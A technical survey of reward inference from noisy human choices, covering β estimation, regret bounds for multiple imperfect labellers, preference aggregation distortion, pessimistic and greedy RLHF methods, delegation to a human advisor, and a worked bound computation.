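Ghosal and colleagues conclude that an analyst who can't estimate β well should err on the low side. Their clearest argument is that with a high estimate, β̂, a single mistake by the person can nearly rule out the true reward function. If the person makes a choice that loses Δ in reward, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−β̂Δ). For a loss of 1, this limit is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.00005 at β̂ = 10.

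Two supporting propositions are false as stated. One is that the true reward has maximum likelihood under any β̂ if the person never errs, and the other is that the posterior becomes more concentrated as β̂ rises. Suppose the only candidate rewards put curry ahead of noodles by 1 or 5, and the person picks curry. Every positive β̂ gives the gap of 5 a higher likelihood, even if the true gap is 1. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities of the gaps of 1 and 5 are equal at β̂ = 0, 42% and 58% at β̂ = 1, and nearly equal again when β̂ is very large. The error does no harm here because both rewards put curry first. The limit on the likelihood after a slip still holds.

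The simulations used a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a reward that gives each colour a weight and a weight vector of length 1. This reward class is bounded, so rescaling the reward can't compensate for a wrong β. The simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards for calibration, then five on the unknown reward. Regret was scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than a random policy. When the person was much noisier than β = 1, estimating β gave clearly lower regret than assuming β̂ = 1, and nearly matched knowing the true value. When the person was less noisy than β = 1, assuming β̂ = 1 did little harm.

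Estimating β also helped with some demonstrators who were not Boltzmann-rational. For demonstrators who were both short-sighted and too attracted to the single best moment of a trajectory, regret was 0.37 with β̂ = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the improvement from fitting β is likely but not certain. Fitting β didn't help with over-optimistic demonstrators. When that bias was strong, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour about equally badly whatever reward it assumed, so it could not be used to identify the true reward.

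When the assistant can choose which feedback to request, β also affects which request is most informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was fairly rational, but less informative when the person was very noisy, even with the same β for both types of feedback. A noisy demonstrator chooses among many actions, most of which reveal little, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two informative options.

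The user study had seven participants. For each of five rewards shown on screen, they gave five comparisons and five demonstrations, which they steered with slippery controls at six steps per second. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four rewards and tested inference on the fifth, for 35 trials in total. Compared with β̂ = 1, a fitted β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for actively chosen feedback (p = 0.0001), but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The t-tests treat the 35 trials as independent, but each person contributed five, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest.

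The advice to guess low suits an assistant that optimises its average estimate of the reward from a few choices, but not one with a KL penalty, because a low β̂ weakens the penalty.

### Many labellers with a limited total deviation

Hiring more labellers averages out their random errors but not the errors they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out when extra labellers stop helping. In each of K episodes, the assistant runs its policy and a fixed reference policy, and M labellers each say which trajectory is better. An ideal labeller would prefer the trajectory from the assistant's policy with probability p*, which is calculated from the true reward using a known function such as the logistic. An actual labeller may deviate from p* in any episode, but the sizes of that labeller's deviations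 add up to at most ω over all K episodes.

Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference, summed over episodes. It can be small even when the loss in reward is large, if the reference is poor. With β = 1, a dish that is better than the reference by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons with it, and a dish that is better by 7 wins 99.9%. Choosing the worse of these two dishes adds only 0.006 to regret but lowers reward by 2.

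For rewards linear in known features and an environment with known dynamics, the regret is at most of order

√(K/M) + ω

apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of features. The first term is sampling error, which falls because the average of M independent labels has 1/M of the variance. The second doesn't fall, because the average of M labellers can deviate by as much in total as any one of them.

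No algorithm can do better in its dependence on K, M and ω. Even with ideal labellers, telling a slightly better option from the rest takes enough trials to cause regret of about √(K/M). For the ω term, suppose one of two dishes would beat the reference with probability ½ + ω/K under ideal labelling and the other with probability ½. If every labeller tosses a fair coin instead, none deviates by more than ω in total, but the labels contain no information about which dish is better. On average, the assistant picks the wrong one half the time and loses ω/2. The argument works for ω up to K/4.

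The two terms are equal when M = K/ω². The table omits constants and uses K = 10,000 and ω = 20, an average deviation of 0.2 percentage points per comparison.

| Labellers M | √(K/M) | √(K/M) + ω | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 40,000 |
| 25 | 20 | 40 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| 400 | 5 | 25 | 4,000,000 |

Increasing the number of labellers from 1 to 25 cuts the bound by two thirds, to 40. Increasing it to 400 takes another 3.75 million labels and cuts the bound to 25. If the average deviation is one percentage point, ω is 100 and the sampling and deviation terms are equal with one labeller. With the same average deviation over 1,000 episodes, they are equal with ten. Longer runs therefore favour fewer labellers, because the term for persistent deviations grows in proportion to K and the sampling term only as √K.

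When the dynamics are unknown, Shi and colleagues add a term of order H√(d³K), where H is the length of an episode and d is the number of features that describe the dynamics. More labels on the same trajectories don't reduce this term because they add no information about the dynamics. With H = 10, d = 4 and K = 10,000, the term is 8,000, close to the largest regret possible.

Ignoring the deviations can lead to regret far larger than ω. Shi and colleagues claim that a standard optimistic algorithm, which pools all labels and allows only for random noise, can have regret of order min(ω√K, K). For the table's values, min(ω√K, K) is 2,000. Their proof converts the problem into a linear bandit with corrupted rewards, but it cites earlier work for the lower bound and doesn't construct the corruption.

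Suppose curry would ideally beat the reference 75% of the time and noodles 50%. With one labeller and K = 10,000, the assistant picks the dish with the highest score, which is the observed win rate plus a bonus of √(2 log K / n), where n is the number of times it has tried the dish. The labeller rejects curry the first 74 times, perhaps after a bad batch, and then judges it ideally. The total deviation is only about 56, but curry's score falls just below 0.5, so the assistant orders noodles from then on and its regret is about 2,500. If the assistant adds ω/n to the bonus, it keeps trying curry until the later labels outweigh the early ones, and the regret is at most about 170.

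The algorithm of Shi and colleagues achieves a similar effect by giving less weight to comparisons where the current estimate is very uncertain, since a few misleading labels there would move the estimate most. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance. Setting this limit to √(K/M) preserves the usual rate, but the guarantee holds only if the true ω does not exceed the limit.

### One reward for people who disagree

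Labellers may disagree because they want different things, though so far any difference from the ideal labeller has counted as an error. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and a shared β. The aim is to maximise average utility across the population.

Suppose a canteen serves 100 people and must choose one dish for everyone. Thirty value curry at 1 and noodles at 0. The other 70 value noodles at 0.2 and curry at 0. Curry has an average utility of 0.30 and noodles 0.14. With β = 5, the first group picks curry 99.3% of the time and the second picks it 26.9% of the time. Curry therefore wins only 48.6% of all comparisons, and a single reward fitted to the pooled data puts noodles ahead by 0.01. The canteen serves noodles and loses 0.16 in average utility, however many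 people it asks.

This happens because the logistic function flattens as preferences get stronger. The curry lovers' preference is five times as strong as the others', but their choice rate is only about twice as far from 50% (49 points instead of 23). A majority with weak preferences can therefore outvote a minority with strong ones.

This disagreement also uses up the deviation budget quickly. A labeller who followed the average utilities would pick curry 69% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the pooled population does. So if each label comes from a randomly chosen person, ω is about 2,000 for 10,000 comparisons, and the deviation bound grows in proportion to K.

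Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. If each person gives one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The usual method fits a single reward and optimises it without a penalty. Its distortion is at most D(β)² and, for large β, at least about β, which is roughly twice D(β).

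| β | D(β) | Upper bound for a single fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Win rates are a better guide to average utility when people choose more noisily. When β is small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line over the whole range of utilities, so win rates are close to a linear function of average utility.

The proofs turn this observation into an inequality. Write U for average utility and ℓ for the slope (σ(β) − ½)/β, where σ is the logistic function. For any two options x and y, the rate at which x beats y satisfies

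win rate − ½ ≤ β [U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)]

This follows from a linear upper limit on each person's choice probability, which averaging over people preserves. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting a reward, looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every other allowed policy, including the best one. The left-hand side of the inequality is then at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the chosen policy. This factor equals D(β), so Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. A fitted reward ranks options by their win rate against an average opponent. The proof for that ranking uses two inequalities of this kind, so the factor in its guarantee is squared.

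Nash learning would not help in the canteen example, because there are only two dishes and noodles win a majority. The distortion there is 0.30/0.14 = 2.1, close to the limit of 2.5. This ratio also depends on where utility is set to zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would reduce it to 1.14 without changing the loss of 0.16, so a regret bound requires converting distortion into a difference. A distortion of 2.5 allows a loss of up to 60% of the best average utility.

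A KL limit can make a fitted reward much worse, with distortion exponential in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular option c, so the fit sacrifices accuracy on the rarely compared pair a and b. A tiny minority loves b while the majority mildly prefers a to b, and the fitted reward wrongly puts b ahead. Without a KL limit this error wouldn't matter, because the policy would choose c. But the reference policy almost never produces c, so the KL limit lets the optimiser choose freely only between a and b. The example depends on collecting comparisons from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Whether the distortion can be exponential when the two match is an open question. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D(β) in either case.

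Repeated comparisons from the same person would help. After ten choices each, the canteen could easily tell most curry lovers from the rest and estimate the two groups' utilities separately. But it would still need to know that β is the same for both groups. A curry lover with a utility of 1 and β = 5 chooses curry with the same probability as one with a utility of 0.2 and β = 25. If the second description is right, curry's average utility is only 0.06, and noodles are the better choice.

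### What labellers believe about the agent

Labels can also be wrong for the agent that learns from them, even if everyone agrees about what is good. Suppose a labeller compares videos of a car taking a short road along a cliff and a car taking a longer, safer road. Preferring the cliff road makes sense if the trained car will drive perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves could learn from that label to take the cliff road and fall off.

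Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model labellers who judge each action by how well they believe the agent will behave afterwards. The ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. If a labeller's belief about the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

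Loss in value ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

For δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 5. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma. The error can make the labeller prefer an action that is worse by at most δ, and the agent loses that amount each time it visits the state. The bound measures loss relative to the best policy that training could have produced, so it excludes any further loss relative to the best policy in the environment.

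The theorem assumes noiseless labels on single steps and a deterministic policy that stores a separate action for each state and follows every label. The proof also assumes that the values in the ideal belief equal the actual action values of the best trained policy, which the definitions don't guarantee. A corollary applies the same formula to several errors, with δ as the largest, but this omits a factor of 2. A labeller who underrates the best action by 0.5 and overrates another by 0.5 may prefer the other action even if it is worse by almost 1. The safe bound is 2δ/(1 − γ), as in the earlier bound for errors in action values.

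Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on agents with limits, which they trained in a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent acted at random with a fixed probability, and simulated labellers assumed a probability that could differ from the real one. The table shows average returns.

| Randomness the labeller assumes | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
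|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gives the best return in three of the four columns, but in the 10% column, assuming a perfect agent works better. The experiment supports the claim that assuming a perfect agent can lower returns, though the size of the mismatch poorly predicts the size of the loss. With an actual randomness of 50%, for example, a labeller who assumes 10% gets a lower return than one who assumes none.

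Real labellers seem to take the agent's abilities into account. In a separate study, participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it drift and crash, or saw no introductory video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster manoeuvre and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues didn't train a car on these labels, so the study doesn't measure how much value would be lost because of the shift. They suggest telling labellers about the agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of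 labelling.

### Which errors more data removes

More comparisons always reduce random sampling error. The table covers the errors that come from the model.

| Source of error | Does more data of the same kind remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β, one menu with free rewards | The scale stays wrong, but the best option is unaffected | Feedback on a known reward |
| Wrong β with a prior over a few rewards | Yes, if the choices favour the right one on average | A lower β̂ while data are scarce |
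| Wrong β with a bounded class, a fixed penalty or mixed feedback | No | A separate β for each kind of feedback |
| Deviations with a fixed total ω | More comparisons reduce the average regret towards zero, but more labellers leave ω in place | An algorithm that allows for ω |
| Deviations that grow in proportion to K | No | Better instructions or different labellers |
| People with different utilities | Asking more people once each does not | Repeated comparisons from each person, and a known β for each |
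| False beliefs about the agent | No, if labellers keep the same belief | Showing labellers what the agent can do |

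## Acting under the remaining uncertainty

Some uncertainty about each reward remains however long the record is. Suppose the analyst can bound it with an error width w(a), so that the true reward R*(a) lies within w(a) of the estimate R̂(a) for every option a. The width accounts for sampling error and can include an allowance for a faulty model of the person. The assistant can then ignore the widths, avoid options with large ones, try those options to learn more, or ask the person to choose.

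### Pessimism

An assistant that ignores the widths and maximises R̂ has regret of at most w(â) + w(a*), by the basic inequality. The dangerous term is w(â), because maximising R̂ tends to pick options with large errors.

A pessimistic assistant maximises R̂ − w, the lowest reward that the estimate allows. If it chooses â, then for any other option a

R*(â) ≥ R̂(â) − w(â) ≥ R̂(a) − w(a) ≥ R*(a) − 2w(a)

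The first and last steps use the error widths, and the middle one holds because â maximises R̂ − w. Regret against a is therefore at most 2w(a). This bound does not depend on the width of the chosen option, w(â), so the data need to cover only the comparator a well.

Suppose option A has an estimated reward of 0.7 ± 0.1 and option B has 0.9 ± 0.8. A pessimistic agent chooses A, because A's lower limit is 0.6 and B's is 0.1.

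| Choice | Lowest possible reward | Largest loss if A is best | Largest loss if B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by pessimism | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| B, by maximising R̂ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Against A, the pessimistic guarantee is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Against B it is 1.6, and the person can actually lose 1.1 if B is worth 1.7 and A only 0.6. Pessimism has larger worst-case regret here than maximising R̂, which always gives the smallest worst-case regret when there are two options with separate error widths. This changes with more options. If a third option C also has an estimate of 0.9 ± 0.8, choosing B can lose 1.6, because C may be worth 1.7 when B is worth 0.1. Choosing A still loses at most 1.1. Pessimism is therefore most useful when there are many options and many of them are poorly known.

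Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a width must describe the gap between an option and some reference. In the pessimistic maximum likelihood of Zhu and colleagues, the reference is a feature vector v. For linear rewards, a policy with average features φ̄ has the width

w = f × √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

Here f is the limit on the data-weighted error in θ, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x that the person compared. The choice of v can determine whether the widths are finite. If two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature. With v = 0, both options have infinite width, although the data may determine the gap between them accurately. With v = (1, 0), the first option's width is at most f. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

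### Where plain maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four options where maximising the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic version has regret of at most a constant times 1/√n with high probability.

The canteen can produce a similar failure. Suppose the person compares curry with noodles n − 1 times and ramen with noodles once. Ramen's true reward is 1 lower than that of noodles, but the person picks ramen in that single comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes ramen's reward as high as the analyst allows, because the only comparison involving ramen favored it. The assistant then orders ramen and loses 1.51, which makes its average loss about 0.41 over all cases. More comparisons of curry with noodles don't help.

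A pessimistic assistant gives ramen a very large width after one comparison. It soon prefers curry, whose gap over noodles it can estimate more and more accurately.

For a reward model trained as a full neural network, the width has no simple formula. Zhu and colleagues point to approximate methods from offline reinforcement learning and to penalties that keep the policy near the data. They see their theorem as theoretical support for such penalties.

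### Gathering comparisons while acting

If the assistant can collect new data as it acts, pessimism also stops it from learning more about B. The assistant keeps choosing A and may lose 1.1 every day.

An optimistic assistant maximises R̂ + w instead. Reversing the previous argument gives

R*(a*) ≤ R̂(a*) + w(a*) ≤ R̂(â) + w(â) ≤ R*(â) + 2w(â)

Regret in each round is now at most twice the width of the chosen option, and choosing an option reduces its width. Suppose the width after k tries is s/√k. An option tried k times then contributes at most 4s√k to total regret. Over T rounds and m options, the total is at most 4s√(mT), so average regret falls like 1/√T.

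In the example, an optimistic learner tries B first, because B could be worth 1.7. If B is really worth 0.1 and A 0.8, each try loses 0.7. The learner is certain to stop trying B once B's width is below 0.35, which takes a little over five times the data that gave the original width of 0.8.

When the assistant learns from comparisons, it also has to choose what to compare B with, because a comparison reduces uncertainty only about the gap between its two options. For pure exploration, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. An assistant that must also keep regret low has to learn about gaps that affect its choice, so Li and Yan compare answers from consecutive policies.

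Their general result measures regret on the KL-penalised objective with penalty weight λ. Total regret grows like

T^((λ+1)/(λ+2))

apart from factors polynomial in the number of options and the reward range. With λ = 0 this is the usual √T, and with λ = 1 it is T^(2/3). Earlier optimistic methods have a √T rate for every λ, but with a factor exponential in the reward range divided by λ. Li and Yan conjecture that removing this factor always requires a slower rate in T.

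For λ > 0, the result assumes that when the person strongly prefers one option to another, the reference policy gives the worse option at most κ times the probability of the better one. The regret bound contains κ^λ, which is only 1.15 for κ = 1,000 and λ = 0.02, so a poor reference policy weakens the guarantee only slightly when the penalty is small.

### Greedy choice under a KL penalty

Wu and colleagues prove that an assistant needs no uncertainty bonus to optimise the KL-penalised objective. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and the person compares them. The algorithm then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and optimises the fitted reward with the KL penalty. It is greedy because it uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty, but the policy still samples its answers at random.

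The rate is fast because a small reward error causes a much smaller loss on this objective. If every reward is within ε of the truth, the loss is at most ε²/(2λ), compared with 2ε for ordinary regret. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the loss is at most 0.005, compared with 0.2 for ordinary regret. If the error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the penalised losses are about 1/t each and their sum grows like log T, while the sum of the ordinary losses grows like √T.

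The greedy policy also has to keep collecting useful data. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probability of every answer within a factor of exp(1/λ) of its reference probability. The greedy policy can therefore still produce any answer that the reference policy can, even if the first few comparisons badly misrepresent that answer. This allows it to explore without optimism, but the regret bound includes a factor of exp(1/λ) as a result.

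Wu and colleagues simulated greedy and optimistic methods with six options and λ = 1. Their learning curves were very similar, though greedy choice accumulated slightly more regret. At λ = 1 the exponential factor is only 2.7, so the simulation does not test the case where the guarantee is weak.

A policy can also have low penalised regret but high ordinary regret. In the canteen example with λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the person's own habit minimises penalised regret, so an assistant that learns it perfectly still has an ordinary regret of 0.34 per lunch.

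Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, evaluates the same kind of greedy learning by "temperature-zero regret", the true reward lost by taking the option with the highest inferred reward. This matches the ordinary regret of a single choice and excludes losses from the random answers used to collect data. Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long learning continues. For a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

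The main assumption is a gap in reward between the best option and the rest. When the reward errors are small compared with this gap, the option with the highest inferred reward is the best one, and the loss is zero. Suppose two options differ in reward by Δ, β is 1, and the assistant picks whichever has won more comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the losses add up to at most about 8/Δ. This bound is 80 for Δ = 0.1 and 800 for Δ = 0.01, so a constant bound for one problem does not give a useful bound for every gap.

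Kang requires the same minimum margin for every reward function in the fitted class, which is a much stronger condition than a margin for the true reward. If the class allows a continuous change from a reward that puts curry first to one that puts noodles first, the two dishes must tie somewhere in between. The condition therefore excludes ordinary linear models with a continuous range of weights, unless all the weights give the same best option. The constant can also be very large, because for pairwise comparisons it contains exp(8B/λ), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. This factor is about 3,000 when B = λ = 1.

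In Kang's online simulation, temperature-zero regret was close to zero well before round 100 at all three penalty strengths. Kang selected a problem in which the best of the six options led by at least 0.27 in every context. The fitted class includes a reward that ties all six options, so, as Kang acknowledges, the simulation illustrates the result without meeting all its assumptions.

| Method | Loss that counts as regret | Total over T rounds | Assumption that does the work |
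|---|---|---|---|
| Basic optimism | True reward lost by the chosen option | √T | Each try reduces the chosen option's width |
| Li and Yan, λ > 0 | Loss in KL-penalised reward | T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)) | The reference does not strongly oppose the person's preferences |
| Wu and colleagues | Loss in KL-penalised reward | exp(1/λ) log T | The penalty keeps policies close to the reference |
| Kang | True reward lost by the top-ranked option | A constant | Every candidate reward has a clear best option |

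### Handing the choice to the person

The assistant can also let the person choose. If two options differ in reward by Δ, a Boltzmann-rational person loses Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)) on average, which is at most 0.28/β. For A and B with β = 1, letting the person choose has an expected loss of at most 0.28, whatever the rewards are. Maximising R̂ could lose 0.7, and pessimism could lose 1.1. With m options, the person's average loss is at most log(m)/β.

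Kosoy develops this idea for sequential tasks in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). At any step, the agent can let an advisor who knows the environment and the reward act in its place. The agent knows neither and never observes the reward, but it sees what the advisor does. It starts with a prior over hypotheses that each specify an environment and a reward function, and one of these hypotheses must be true.

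The advisor can make mistakes, but their most likely action must be optimal, and they must be less likely to take an action the more long-run value it loses. A sufficiently rational Boltzmann advisor meets this condition. The condition makes delegation informative when no single action looks good under all the plausible hypotheses. Those hypotheses then imply different best actions and therefore different advisor behavior, so watching the advisor helps the agent tell them apart.

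The agent acts alone when some action has a small enough expected loss, counting all later consequences, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. For a fixed set of hypotheses, an advisor with fixed β, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total regret over T steps is of order T^(2/3)/β. A reader's comment on Kosoy's post explains the exponent. If the threshold for acting alone is an expected loss of T^(−1/3)/β, the agent's own actions lose at most T^(2/3)/β over T steps. Each delegation provides information of order T^(−2/3), because by Pinsker's inequality the information depends on the square of the difference in predicted behaviour. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it needs about T^(2/3) delegations, and each loses about 1/β through the advisor's mistakes. A lower threshold would reduce the loss from the agent's own actions but increase the loss from delegating.

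For a million steps and β = 1, ignoring constants, the threshold is 0.01 and the agent delegates about 10,000 times. The two losses total about 20,000, or 0.02 per step. If each delegation also takes some of the advisor's time, that adds a further loss for each of the roughly 10,000 delegations.

Delegation matters most when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose one action closes the canteen permanently. An optimistic agent might try it to find out whether the person likes the result, and no later data could undo the loss. A delegating agent leaves the choice to the advisor because the action would be disastrous under a hypothesis the agent has not yet ruled out. If closure loses 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps, the total loss is 100. A Boltzmann advisor with β = 1 who accounts for that loss is exp(−100) times as likely to close the canteen as to take the best action.

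This protection depends on the exponential formula holding even for enormous losses, but real people also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to value. If the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of closing the canteen by accident at each delegation, the risk over 10,000 delegations is about 1%.

Kosoy also allows for "corrupt" states, where someone has manipulated the advisor or sabotaged the channel that carries the advisor's actions. The theorem then requires the advisor to avoid corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards. Kosoy calls this requirement much too strong in general. The requirement that the advisor know the environment is easier to relax. If the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent approaches the best performance possible given those beliefs.

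Kosoy's later post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), assumes less about the advisor. A "sane" advisor avoids catastrophic actions, which lose a fixed share of long-run value, and gives some positive probability to a nearly optimal action, though their most likely action can be a poor one. But it also assumes that the agent observes the reward directly and that the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Because the reward is observed, the result no longer bounds the regret of acting on an inferred reward.

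Total regret also rises, to order T^(3/4). With N hypotheses and an advisor who takes a best action with probability at least ε, the average loss per step is of order (N⁶ log N/(εT))^(1/4), and it is larger in environments that settle slowly. With ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, it takes about 230 billion steps to bring the average loss below 0.1, ignoring the constant. Kosoy also notes that it is unrealistic to assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, especially if the AI is meant to help prevent catastrophes.

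### When the person is still learning

An advisor who doesn't yet know what they like can't provide the information that delegation relies on. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). Each day the advisor requests a dish, and the assistant sees the request and orders either that dish or another. The advisor then eats it and learns how good it is, but the assistant never observes the reward. Regret is the total true reward lost over all days because of what the assistant orders.

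If the person already knows their preferences, assistance is easy. Suppose requests are independent and the best dish is the most likely one. The assistant orders the dish with the most requests so far, and its expected total regret, however many days pass, is at most

Σ (R*(a*) − R*(a)) / (√f(a*) − √f(a))²

where the sum covers the other dishes and f is the probability of a request. For the canteen's 50%, 30% and 20%, this gives 34. The person would lose that much in about 100 days without help. An agent that learns from its own noisy rewards can't generally match this, because its total regret must grow at least like log T.

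The same assistant can fail when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose curry is always worth 0.5, while ramen varies but averages 0.7. The person's first bowl of ramen is bad, so they request curry from then on. The assistant sees a long run of curry requests and keeps ordering it, and the person loses an average of 0.2 a day indefinitely. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a greedy learner, who requests whatever has been best so far, meets an assistant that follows the most frequent request. More days of observation don't correct the mistake, because the person never tries ramen again and so keeps requesting curry.

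The assistant can fix this by exploring on the person's behalf. It schedules every dish infinitely often, but on a shrinking share of days. On the other days, it orders the dish the person has requested most often. If it schedules each of the two dishes on 100 of the first 10,000 days, exploration takes up 2% of the time. After repeated bowls of ramen, the person corrects their opinion and changes their requests. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret approaches zero if the person requests the dish with the best average to date more often than any other dish, but their proof doesn't give a rate.

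A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose each meal is either a success or a failure. Someone who repeats a dish after a success and switches at random after a failure never settles on the best one. If two dishes succeed 80% and 50% of the time, this person eats the worse one on 29% of days and averages about 0.09 fewer successes a day than someone who always eats the better one. But each request to the assistant reveals whether the last meal succeeded, so the assistant can reconstruct every reward and use an ordinary bandit algorithm, with total regret of order log T. The assistant has to know that the person follows this rule, because the same requests would mean something different from someone with settled preferences.

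### When each approach fits

Pessimism suits a fixed record that covers at least one good option well, particularly when many other options are poorly known. Maximising R̂ is usually good enough when there are only two options or the widths are small compared with the reward gaps. Optimism requires that the assistant can collect new data and that mistakes are minor and reversible. Greedy choice is simpler to compute and works well when the KL-penalised objective is the actual goal and λ isn't too small, but its guarantee weakens quickly as λ falls. Delegation is better when one wrong action could do permanent damage, provided the advisor is available and recognises the danger. If the person doesn't yet know what they like, the assistant should first help them try the options, as long as this is safe.

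## A bound computed from start to finish, and how to check one

Suppose a person chooses 1,000 times from a menu of five options, with β = 2. The true rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. An assistant knows β but not the rewards, and we want to bound how much the person could lose if the assistant takes over.

### From 1,000 choices to a regret bound

The Boltzmann formula turns the rewards into choice probabilities. The last column is a typical record, with every count at its expected value.

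| True reward R* | exp(2R*) | Probability | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.389 | 0.421 | 421 |
| 0.8 | 4.953 | 0.282 | 282 |
| 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.155 | 155 |
| 0.2 | 1.492 | 0.085 | 85 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.057 | 57 |

The assistant sees only the counts, so it needs a limit on how far they can stray from the true probabilities. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, quote the standard result, which Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003. In its simplest form, for n independent choices among m options,

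P(L1 distance ≥ ε) ≤ (2^m − 2) exp(−nε²/2)

The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of options. Five options form 32 sets, and all but the empty set and the full menu can have an error. For each of these 30 sets, Hoeffding's inequality says the record overestimates the set's probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). Underestimating one set's probability means overestimating its complement's by the same amount, and the complement is also among the 30, so these bounds cover errors in both directions. Adding them shows that the L1 distance is ε or more with probability at most 30 exp(−nε²/2).

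Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(2 log(600)/1000) = 0.113. Total variation is half of that, so δ = 0.057. The TV-to-regret bound then gives

Regret ≤ (1/2) log[(0.421 + 0.057)/(0.421 − 0.057)] = 0.14

An analyst who knows only that the favourite of five options has a share of at least 1/5 gets 0.29.

The actual regret is zero because the assistant picks the best option, and the record is good enough to show this. With 95% confidence, the favourite's true probability is at least 0.364 and the runner-up's is at most 0.339, so no other option can be better. About 660 choices with the same frequencies would have been enough. Because of random variation, though, only about five in six records of 1,000 choices would show a large enough lead. An analyst who knows the favourite's share but not the runner-up's is left with the bound of 0.14.

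The choice of inequality also affects the result. *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) compares several of the inequalities in the table.

| Method | Limit on δ | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, largest error in any one option | 0.051 | 0.12 |
| Weissman | 0.057 | 0.14 |
| McDiarmid | 0.074 | 0.18 |
| Method of types for KL, then Pinsker | 0.117 | 0.29 |
| Hoeffding for each option, errors added up | 0.129 | 0.32 |

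The first row gives the smallest bound because the regret proof needs only the error in single options. Its advantage grows with the number of options. For 1,000 options and 1,000 choices, it limits δ to 0.073, while Weissman's inequality gives 0.59. Total variation is still convenient when the analyst must add an error in the human model, which is often measured the same way. Mardia and colleagues prove a tighter L1 inequality, but it helps only when the number of options is at least about four fifths of the number of choices.

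All of these limits are cautious. The average total variation distance for this person after 1,000 choices is only about 0.023.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the same observed frequencies. All the bounds use Weissman's inequality.

| Change | Bound from the favourite's share | Bound with the runner-up's share too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0 |
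| 99% confidence | 0.15 | 0 |
| 7,200 choices | 0.05 | 0 |
| The person decides afresh only every tenth time | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Real choices differ from the Boltzmann model by a TV of 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| The same difference, with unlimited choices | 0.12 | 0 |
| β may be as low as 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
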